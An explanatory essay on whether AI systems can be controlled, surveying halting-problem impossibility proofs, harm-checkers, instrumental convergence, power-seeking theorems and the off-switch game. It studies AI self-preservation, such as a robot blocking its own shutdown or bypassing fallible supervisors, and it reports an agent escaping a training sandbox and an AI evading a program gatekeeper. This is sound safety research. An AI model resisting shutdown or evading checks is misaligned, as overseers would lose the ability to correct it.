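# Uncontrollable AI Systems and Developers' Promises Not to Build Them

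## What it would mean for an AI system to be beyond human control

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) have said they would refuse to build a system people could not control. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who head OpenAI, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its own future (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The same day, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he believes developers can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told an interviewer that "if we can't align it we should not build it" (The News International, 2026, *Microsoft executives draw a red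 line on how much control AI should have*).

Whether anyone could build a system that people cannot control, and whether a developer's promise not to build one makes anyone safer, both depend on what "control" means, and the companies do not all mean the same thing. Suleyman would stop where alignment fails, that is, where a system's aims do not match what people intend. OpenAI founders Altman and Brockman also worry that people may be unable to control an aligned system, so a company could pass Suleyman's test and still build what they fear. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes them as writing that, even if alignment succeeds, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

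### Basic terms

Control over an AI system is people's ability to tell when it needs correcting, redirecting or shutting down, and to do so. A driving instructor with a second brake has control over a learner's driving because the instructor can see the car drift and stop it. An instructor who had no brake or could not see the road would lack that control. An AI system is uncontrollable if people lack this ability and cannot regain it without unacceptable harm or expense.

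Control in this sense does not require literal obedience. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argues against making obedience the goal because orders can be ambiguous or contradict one another, and following them literally can be dangerous, as when a car halts on a level crossing the moment a passenger says "stop". Yampolskiy also gathers more than thirty definitions of the control problem and related problems from other writers. Some require a machine to stay strictly under human command, while others require only that it not want to do bad things.

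That other requirement is alignment: the match between what a system aims at and what its developers or users intend. A shop that wants satisfied customers but pays its staff per sale has an alignment problem if the staff sell people things they will bring back. Worley, whose *Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem* Yampolskiy quotes, gives an exact version. Take an AI system A, a person H and a set of choices X, and let U_A and U_H be functions that give each choice a number, higher for better. Then A is aligned with H over X if, for every pair of choices x and y,

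U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

Whenever the person (H) likes y at least as much as x, so does the system (A). A system indifferent between all choices also passes, so the condition is weaker than it looks. The formula does not include what H can see or stop. A house-sitter who runs your home exactly as you would wish while you are out of reach on a mountain is aligned with you, but you have no control over them. Worley's fuller statement adds that H must know enough about A to believe that A shares H's values, which gives H some of the knowledge that control requires but none of the power to act.

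Containment means limiting what a system can reach or affect, whatever its aims. A fence keeps a dog off the road whether or not the dog wants to go there, and a developer can limit a model in the same way by running it on computers with no internet connection.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chess programs already play far better than world champions, but their advantage is limited to chess. A superintelligence would have a similar advantage over engineers, lawyers, generals and AI researchers in their own fields. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so the size of the gap matters to them as well as the absolute level of capability.

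In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. This matters for control because a new generation of systems may arrive before people have finished studying the last one. Amodei proposes legal limits on the speed of this process to keep it from becoming complete.

### How a model learns and how an agent acts

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word in a text, and software adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The software repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader (a person, another model or an automatic test) scores each attempt. The software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring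 behaviour more likely.

Engineers choose the text, tasks and grader used to train a model, then test it to find out how it behaves. They do not write down what it will do in each situation. A model can earn a high score by doing what its developers wanted or by doing something else that the grader happens to reward, and the developers cannot tell which from the score alone.

An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop. The program supplies a goal and a list of permitted actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending an email. The model writes an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes the next action. A long task can take thousands of steps, and some agents can start other agents to share the work.

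People can intervene in an AI system by retraining it, taking away its tools, reading the record of its actions or stopping the program. Retraining works only if the developers know which behaviour to train against, and taking away tools makes the system less useful. Reading the record helps only if somebody does it in time, and stopping the program is enough only if no copy is running elsewhere.

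### Three meanings of "uncontrollable"

Someone who calls an AI system uncontrollable may mean that nobody can guarantee its behaviour, that it would resist correction, or that it is too fast or complex to supervise even if it doesn't resist. Suppose a bank puts a program in charge of paying its suppliers.

Suppose an AI agent handles twenty invoices a day. A clerk checks each payment before any money moves, and the agent stops when told to. The clerk has control over the agent even though nobody can prove that it will judge every possible invoice correctly, just as a hospital has control over a surgeon whose steadiness it cannot prove.

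A short, conventional program could replace the agent, handle the same twenty invoices, and lock out anyone who tries to switch it off. Engineers who had read every line could guarantee exactly what it would do, including the lockout, and the clerk would see and understand every payment. But the program would still lack corrigibility, the researchers' word for a disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting.

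Suppose a program pays a million invoices an hour. Engineers have proved that it follows its written rule, and it stops whenever a clerk tells it to. But the rule pays some suppliers twice, and the clerk doesn't know to stop it until the error shows up in the accounts weeks later.

People lose control of an AI system if its resistance leaves them unable to act, or if it is too fast or complex for them to know what action to take. Both can happen at once, since a system that nobody can supervise could resist without anyone noticing. People can have the power and knowledge to control a system even if nobody can guarantee how it will behave, so a proof that nobody can guarantee this does not by itself show that the system is uncontrollable.

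Yampolskiy would not accept this. He concludes that people can at best hope for safer AI, never entirely safe AI, and that there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's existence is at stake. He sets this strict standard because people may get several attempts at the easier control problems but only one at the hardest. Amodei rejects the standard. He thinks nobody can reduce the risks of anything to zero, but that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. I think much of this dispute is about how small a risk people should accept when they cannot try again, and a theorem would not settle that.

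### In principle or for now, briefly or for good

An AI system might be uncontrollable in principle, meaning that no method could ever control it, or uncontrollable only for now, meaning that nobody has yet found a method that works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, similarly distinguishes between using "impossible" to mean ruled out by a mathematical proof from stated axioms and using it to mean "I can't see any way to do that". Impossibility in principle is very hard to establish because the claim covers every design and method anyone might think of, and one counterexample refutes it. Yudkowsky compares making such a claim to declaring that nobody can build a heavier-than-air flying machine.

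Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who think AI can be controlled. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and he knows of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that the control problem can be solved. Both points are fair, and together they leave the question open. Yampolskiy also chooses to study the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself, because a solution there would cover all the easier cases. But a proof that such a system can't be controlled would not show that lesser systems can't be. He accepts that people can fully control a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, and many possible systems fall between that and a self-improving superintelligence.

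If a system is uncontrollable only with current methods, a developer who promises not to build it may just have to wait for better ones. Altman and Brockman have this at least partly in mind, since Constantin reported that the limits they propose could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. But if some kind of system were uncontrollable in principle, no improvement in methods would release the developer from the promise, and the developer would have to give up building it for good.

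Losses of control also differ in how long they last. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain it. The company could still halt the work, so any loss of control was not permanent. A loss is permanent if nobody can reverse it without causing more harm than people would accept, and this can happen even if the system doesn't resist. For example, a country might let AI systems run its power grid until the last engineers who could run it by hand have retired. It could still switch the systems off, but doing so would cause an indefinite blackout.

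### Early history of the idea

Alan Turing raised the prospect of machines beyond human control in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He proposed to educate a machine rather than program it in full. A schoolmaster would teach it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, and the machine would come to favour whatever had led to good outcomes before. This resembles reinforcement learning, even in that the schoolmaster would have no detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings. Supposing such machines were possible, Turing predicted that they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred his audience to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* but gave hardly any account of why greater intelligence would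 lead to control.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued against the assumption that a machine can only give back what people have put into it and so must always remain open to human interference. Checkers programs that learned from their own games could already beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they made, but he worried that they would understand it too late, like a driver who sees a wall only after hitting it.

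People need information as well as a working switch to stop a machine in time. Wiener compared lacking that information to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are sound but the patient cannot stand because they get no feedback about where their limbs are. If a machine handles data faster than its makers can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The factory does not resist being stopped, but its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

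Wiener concluded from this that if people use a machine they cannot interrupt effectively, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. On this view, people must rely on alignment once they have lost control. He imagined a machine trained on war games that wins on points at the cost of national survival. He mentioned resistance only in passing, when he observed that slaveholders wanted slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, and that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

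The statistician I. J. Good contributed the idea of recursive self-improvement. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds a first version of the argument in Good's work of 1959, but the well-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The machine's ability to design better ones is nearly true by definition, but an explosion also requires that improvements not become so much harder to make that progress slows down. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough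 to tell them how to keep it under control.

The question of how to keep a superintelligence under control was known as the control problem by 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Bostrom sorted the proposed answers into two families, which Yampolskiy summarises. Capability control limits the harm a system can do, through a restricted environment, a shut-off mechanism or a tripwire that signals trouble. Motivational control tries to give the system aims that would keep it from causing harm even without those restraints. These correspond roughly to containment and alignment. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control can serve only as a temporary measure against a superintelligence. He thinks developers would probably have to build in the right motivation while designing the system, before anyone had seen it at work.

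## What mathematical proofs say about guaranteeing control

If developers must get a superintelligence right the first time, they need a way to check it before running it. The ideal tool would be a program that could read any AI system's code and correctly report whether running it would ever harm people. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that nobody can write such a program. Their proof builds on an older result that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

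### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that counts down from ten and stops at zero finishes, and one that starts at ten and keeps adding one never does. A harder case, adapted from *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), is a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians know of no such number below 4 × 10^18, and in November 2026 they still had no proof that none exists. If you ran the program and it stopped, you would have your answer, but as long as it kept running you could not tell whether it would stop later.

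Solving the halting problem would require a single procedure that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, in finite time, whether the program will stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Suppose somebody had written one, called the checker. A programmer could then write a second program that gives its own code to the checker, loops for ever if the checker predicts it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts it will loop for ever. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, and a programmer could do the same to any other checker. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare the checker to a library catalogue that records whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails if an author looks up their own book's entry and does the opposite.

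In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to behaviour in general. His theorem covers any yes-or-no question about what a program does, such as whether it ever prints the letter X, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than a hundred lines, which anyone can answer by counting. Whether a program ever harms people is a question about what it does, so the theorem applies.

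### A perfect harm-checker

Alfonseca and colleagues prove the case of harm directly, in four steps.

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect harm-checker. Given any program and its input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Pick any program P. Write a new program that first runs P, sealed off from the outside world so that P itself cannot hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
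3. If P stops, the new program moves on to its second instruction and does harm. If P runs for ever, the new program never reaches that instruction and is harmless.
4. The harm-checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether P stops. Since P could be any program, the harm-checker would solve the halting problem, and Turing proved that nothing can.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could run any program and that at least one of the things it can do is harmful. Checking it would then mean checking every program. They call a system containable if some control strategy blocks its actions whenever they would harm people and allows them otherwise. Locking the system in a vault would not meet this definition, because a vault also blocks harmless actions. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect filter, but not limits on what a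 system can reach. Alfonseca and colleagues object to complete isolation because people would give up the benefits of the superintelligence.

The Max Planck Society publicized the result under the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem supports. People can often notice that a system needs stopping, and stop it, without having predicted everything it would do, as a driving instructor does with a learner.

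### What the theorem leaves open

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied that engineers study particular programs and don't need a checker that works for all of them. They pointed out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is plainly safe.

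Engineers can also prove things about programs that never finish. Consider one that controls the valve filling a water tank:

*Read the water level. If it is below two metres, open the valve; otherwise close it. Wait one second and repeat.*

This program runs for ever and may receive any sequence of readings. But every reading is either below two metres or at least two metres, and in the second case the program closes the valve. So it never leaves the valve open after a reading of two metres or more. The proof doesn't cover whether the readings match the water level, though. If the sensor sticks at one metre, the tank overflows even though the program does exactly what the engineers proved it would.

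Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that proofs like this could cover a superintelligence. Engineers have produced them for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas developers would write a superintelligence in a general-purpose programming language and give it the state of the world as input. The language is no obstacle, since an engineer could write the valve program in the same one. Taking the world as input is a much bigger obstacle, because somebody would have to state in mathematical terms what counts as harm and how the system's actions lead to it, which is the problem of the stuck sensor on a vast scale. This is a good reason to expect such a proof to be very hard to find, but it doesn't show that none exists.

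CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, since developers could build one that cannot. Such a system would be less useful, because many agents work by writing and running programs. CSER also accepts that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice even when no theorem proves that they must be, and regards this as a great potential source of risk.

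Pérez-Acle studies an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each program may run, under a rule such as "never open the safe". Anyone who watches an unsafe program for long enough will see it open the safe, but watching a program that has not yet opened it cannot show that it never will. The gatekeeper can avoid having to predict this by using a monitor that blocks the operation when a program attempts it. This works because opening a safe is a single, recognisable event. Harm to people often is not. For example, the owner of Wiener's bottle factory learned six months too late that the factory should have stopped.

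Another option is a cautious checker, which approves a program only if it can prove the program safe. The eBPF verifier, which decides what extra programs may run inside the core of an operating system, works this way. A cautious checker never approves a harmful program, but it rejects some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to write, for any cautious checker, a harmless program that the checker must reject. The program opens the safe if the checker approves it and otherwise does nothing. The crudest cautious rule is to reject any program that contains the forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle applied this rule to every possible machine of a very simple type, and it approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states but only 47.3% of those with five. Alfonseca and colleagues write that even in the best case people must live with some errors when they judge whether a machine is harmful.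 With a cautious checker, all of those errors can be rejections of harmless programs.

A time limit also removes the impossibility. To find out whether a program would open the safe within an hour, the gatekeeper can run it for an hour in a sealed environment. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case, because a programmer can again write a program that does the opposite of the checker's verdict. Running a program to the end may take far too long, because even a machine with 300 bits of memory, less than this sentence takes up, can go through 2^300 states before it has to repeat one, more than the number of atoms in the universe.

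Such hard cases are rare among programs that nobody designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs in the group of longest programs, but watching for 64 steps missed only two in the whole collection, and watching for 128 missed none. But an AI system trying to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper would not write programs at random. The worst case therefore matters much more if a system resists control than if it merely makes mistakes.

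### Systems that always stop

Melo and colleagues accept the halting-problem argument and conclude that developers should build systems that always halt, rather than try to check arbitrary ones. The most common kind of neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so it always finishes. If each input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and in principle one could test them all. For hundred-character messages at eight bits per character, the number of possible inputs has 241 digits, so Melo and colleagues prefer a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each output, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with an acceptable stock reply, so the combined system cannot produce anything the judge would reject.

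The guarantee does not hold for agents, because an agent's loop may run forever even if every step in it finishes. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a score to maximise, with a penalty for running time that eventually outweighs any reward. The counter is the stronger measure because it stops the agent whatever its goal, while the penalty works only if the system actually tries to maximise that score. Neither would undo what the agent had already done or stop other programs it had started elsewhere.

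Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned, but only ensures that a procedure exists for finding out whether it is. That procedure also requires defining what the judge should accept, which they identify as the main practical difficulty.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that even if engineers can verify one fixed system that halts, the guarantee does not extend to a system that rewrites itself, because each rewrite makes it a different system. The paper uses Rice's theorem to conclude that no procedure can tell, for every system, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next modification. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI system could not solve this by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI system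 would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own.

This result is also about a checker that must be right every time. Developers could permit only modifications that come with a proof of safety, a method called proof-carrying code. A simple program can check such a proof even if only a far more capable system could have found it. Gumbau Mezquita rightly regards such methods as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, since the system would have to forgo some safe improvements that nobody could prove safe. A developer could accept that loss, although one racing rivals might not want to.

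### Impossibility results from other fields

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, drawing on the halting problem and on results from control theory, voting theory and other fields. Each result has its own assumptions, and some of the results concern something other than control.

One of Yampolskiy's arguments uses self-reference, as Turing's proof does. If an AI system is ordered to "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying and obeys by disobeying, so no system can carry out every possible order. This is a sound argument against complete literal obedience, which Yampolskiy does not want anyway. But a sergeant could give a private the same order without losing control of the private, and a person who gave it to an AI system could still switch the system off.

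W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from control theory, is roughly that a regulator needs as many different responses as there are kinds of disturbance for it to counter. A superintelligence could do far more things than its supervisors could answer one by one. The law is a more serious problem for steering a running system in detail, where each mistake may need its own correction, than for switching the system off. Ashby assumed that the same response to two different disturbances leads to two different outcomes, but switching a system off leads to much the same outcome whatever the system was doing, so one response can deal with many disturbances.

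Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting shows that when people rank three or more options, no rule can always combine their rankings into a collective one while meeting a few modest conditions, one of which is that no single person's ranking always prevails. An AI system that tried to follow the wishes of humanity as a whole would face this difficulty, as parliaments do. But the difficulty concerns what the system should aim at rather than whether people can control it. The theorem does not cover a choice between two options, such as leaving a system on or switching it off.

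Yampolskiy has a reply to these objections, because he asks how humanity can remain safely in control "while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". People get no benefit from a system they keep switched off or a checker that rejects nearly everything. Pérez-Acle's results partly support him, since they show that people who insist on certainty have to give up some usefulness. None of these theorems establishes how much they would have to give up in practice.

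Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, also use the halting problem to argue that perfect alignment is unattainable. They propose letting AI agents with different aims keep one another in check. To explore this, they staged ten ethical debates among language models, totaling 1,029 comments, in which some participants deliberately argued provocative positions. The openly available models shifted their opinions much more often than the proprietary ones. The experiment provides evidence about how easily models change what they say in a debate, but it did not test whether a group of agents could restrain one that was doing harm.

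### The cost of reaching agreement

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asked how long people and capable AI systems would take to agree on what the systems should do. The fullest results are in a later version, Nayebi (2026), *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*. In this model, N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on M objectives. Each objective f_j gives every possible situation a score between 0 and 1, and there are D possible situations. The agents start with different information and different beliefs about which situations are likely. They tell one another what score they expect and revise their beliefs after each message. They have reached agreement when, for every objective j and every pair of agents i and k,

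Pr( |E_i[f_j] − E_k[f_j]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ,

where E_i[f_j] is the score that agent i expects on objective j. In words, the scores that any two agents expect differ by at most ε, except with a probability below δ.

Nayebi proves that in some cases the agents must exchange at least on the order of M N² log(1/ε) bits, regardless of how intelligent they are or how they organise the conversation. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the communication required, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. This is manageable for a short list of objectives. With 100 objectives, 10 agents and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives about 66,000 bits, or eight kilobytes, ignoring a constant factor. The amount of communication becomes prohibitive if there are as many objectives as possible situations. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the world produce more than a million situations, and each additional fact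 doubles the number. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should settle on a small set.

Agents with limited computing power may need far longer. Nayebi considers two such agents that have one objective and tolerances as loose as ε = δ = ½, and that must also pass a test of resembling ideal reasoners. For this case, he calculates an upper bound far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. The bound applies to one method of communicating, and a different method might need much less time.

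Rare situations cause much of the difficulty in guaranteeing control. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million conversations, developers who sample ten thousand have about a one in a hundred chance of seeing it. For this reason, Nayebi calls reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores in a way its developers did not want, "globally inevitable". The mathematics supports only the narrower claim that a limited sample will leave some rare situations unexamined. What a system does in those situations depends on how its training carries over to them, which the mathematical model does not cover. The narrower claim does support Nayebi's advice that developers concentrate their testing where a mistake would be worst instead of sampling evenly.

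Agreement about objectives, like alignment, does not give people the power to stop a system. Nayebi's follow-up work addresses control more directly by proposing a small set of values meant to make a system corrigible.

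## Models of why a goal-directed system might resist correction

A goal-directed AI system might resist correction because being corrected could keep it from achieving its goal. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that even a system with a harmless goal may do harm unless its designers take care, because it will tend to protect itself and acquire resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Nobody has given it a survival instinct, but it can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off on the way to the café. If it picks whichever action makes coffee most likely, it therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

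Bostrom stated the general claim, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, in 2012. Some things, such as staying in operation or having money, make success more likely for many goals in many situations. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these things, whatever their ultimate goals. When researchers write that such an agent "prefers" an outcome, they mean that it ranks the outcome higher when choosing what to do, without implying that it has feelings.

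The argument also covers attempts to change a system's goal. Suppose the developers decide that the robot should fetch tea. It would then fetch less coffee, so its present goal gives it a reason to resist the change, even if it has worked out that the developers wanted tea all along. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) replies that rational pursuit of a goal does not require keeping the goal. That may be right, but developers would still have a practical worry. A system that scores every plan by its present goal will give a low score to any plan in which somebody replaces that goal, even if accepting the replacement would be rational.

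### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the informal argument into theorems. It models the world as a set of states, each with a reward, and an agent that moves between them to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose the agent can either shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose one of three others, where it will remain. If someone assigns the four rewards at random, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest, so staying on is the best choice 75% of the time. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, the figure would be 99%.

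The theorems do not require random rewards. Any four different numbers, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of those put the 10 somewhere the agent can reach only by staying on. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. They define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the reward it could collect from there, averaged over many possible goals. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown outcome is worth ½ on average, while the best of the three outcomes that require staying on is worth ¾.

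They also conjecture, but have not proved, that agents with a long enough view would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else. Their theorems cover agents that choose perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe, and they point out that trained systems rarely choose perfectly. They also accept that developers usually try to specify good rewards rather than picking them blindly.

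The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the counting itself in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine outcomes in the example above and the other three stay as they were, 75% of random rewards favour going to Dreamland. If the count predicts behaviour, developers can cure resistance to shutdown by adding more harmless outcomes. If a capable agent would instead treat all nine outcomes as much the same as being off, the number of outcomes is not a good guide to what it would do. This is a strong objection, because the 75% depends on how the modeller divides up the possibilities.

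Thorstad also separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system with several goals could likewise choose not to take power that would be useful to it.

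Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests Bostrom's claim by supposing that an agent's desires are random. He finds that such an agent is still biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, which supports part of Bostrom's list. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but that this need not lead an agent to disempower people. A world in which people can no longer act may offer the agent fewer options, since it has fewer others to deal with. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals contains at least some truth, but may be of limited help in predicting what agents will do.

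### Trained models and random rewards

Training makes some goals far more likely than others. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to allow for this in a 2023 paper. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out their argument and criticises it. They count only the reward functions that would have produced the right behaviour in every situation the agent met in training, and assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these. Training does not fix the rewards in new situations, so the counting argument applies again there. For every learned reward function that favours shutdown, there is an equally likely one in which the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, this second function favours staying on. Shutdown becomes less likely as the number of such states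 grows.

Thorstad objects that learning generalizes to new situations. Someone who has learned about theft in general will know not to steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Giving them more bad options, such as using the snake to frighten children, hardly makes them more likely to do wrong. Language models also generalize, though imperfectly, so a model that declines to steal a garden snake will probably decline to steal an albino one.

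Training sometimes produces the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a setting with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks such failures become rarer and milder as systems learn from more varied data. To illustrate this, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about control, because a model that answers an ethical question correctly may still act badly thousands of steps into a task where nobody asks it such a question.

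Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) answers one part of the criticism by dropping the assumption that agents choose perfectly. It is enough that a decision-maker is "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings can redirect it towards many different outcomes, as changing the address redirects a satnav. For trained models, the prediction still holds only so far as they optimise the reward they were trained on. The argument still relies on counting settings, so it does not answer the objection that training makes some settings much more likely than others.

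The theorems therefore cannot establish how probable resistance is. The objections do not apply to a more modest claim, because it involves no counting. If a system chooses actions by their consequences for some goal, expects to achieve more of that goal by staying on, and gives no weight to what people want, it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Researchers have tried to design systems that violate at least one of these conditions.

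### The off-switch game

One approach is to have the system serve people's wishes while leaving it unsure what those wishes are. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person in charge, propose the action and wait, which lets the person switch it off, or switch itself off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability p and −10 otherwise, and shutdown is worth 0. Acting at once is then worth

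10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

If the robot defers, the person decides, but makes the wrong choice at rate e. A good action goes ahead with probability p(1 − e) and a bad one with probability (1 − p)e, so deferring is worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e.

A robot that thinks the action is probably good gains from deferring instead of acting only if e is below 1 − p, the chance that the robot is wrong about the action. It therefore defers only to a person who is less likely to be wrong than it is.

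| Chance that the action is good (p) | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Value of deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time | Robot defers if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

A person who is right 95% of the time could stop the first robot, but the second would bypass them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a person who makes no mistakes, and does better if it has any doubt about whether its action is good, because the person's decision gives it information. They also accept that deference is sometimes wrong. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any robot beliefs and any pattern of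 human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

The game's implications for superintelligence are discouraging, because the more a system knows, the closer p gets to 1 and the closer to perfect its supervisors must be before it will defer to them. In the model, they lose little when it ignores them if its confidence is justified. But a robot might be 99% sure of actions that turn out well only 60% of the time. It would then calculate that it should bypass anyone who errs more than 1% of the time, even though people who err 5% of the time would prevent most of its mistakes.

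Programmer error could cause such overconfidence. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which mistakes in the rewards that a system considers possible remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give a cruder example. Programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, leave it to find out what satisfies people, and assume that they can stop it by showing their displeasure. The system investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It is certain that it should drug people and unsure only which drug to use, so it still has a reason to resist being switched off.

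Developers cannot solve this by making a system as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with too little confidence in its estimates becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their game also has only one round, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable its off switch, get its information there and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the robot and the person each know things that the other does not. There, giving either of them more information can make the robot defer less, so better-informed supervisors do not always have more control.

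All these versions assume that the robot is already trying to do what is good for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that getting a system to do this is itself a hard unsolved problem. Developers cannot rely on the result until they have solved that problem, and by then they need the off switch less.

### Making a system indifferent to its off switch

Soares and colleagues assume that the developers have mistakenly given the system a flawed goal. They look for a way to combine that goal with a shutdown button that the system has no reason to interfere with. They want the system to shut down when someone presses the button, to neither prevent nor cause a press, to build other systems only if those also obey shutdown, and otherwise to pursue its normal goal.

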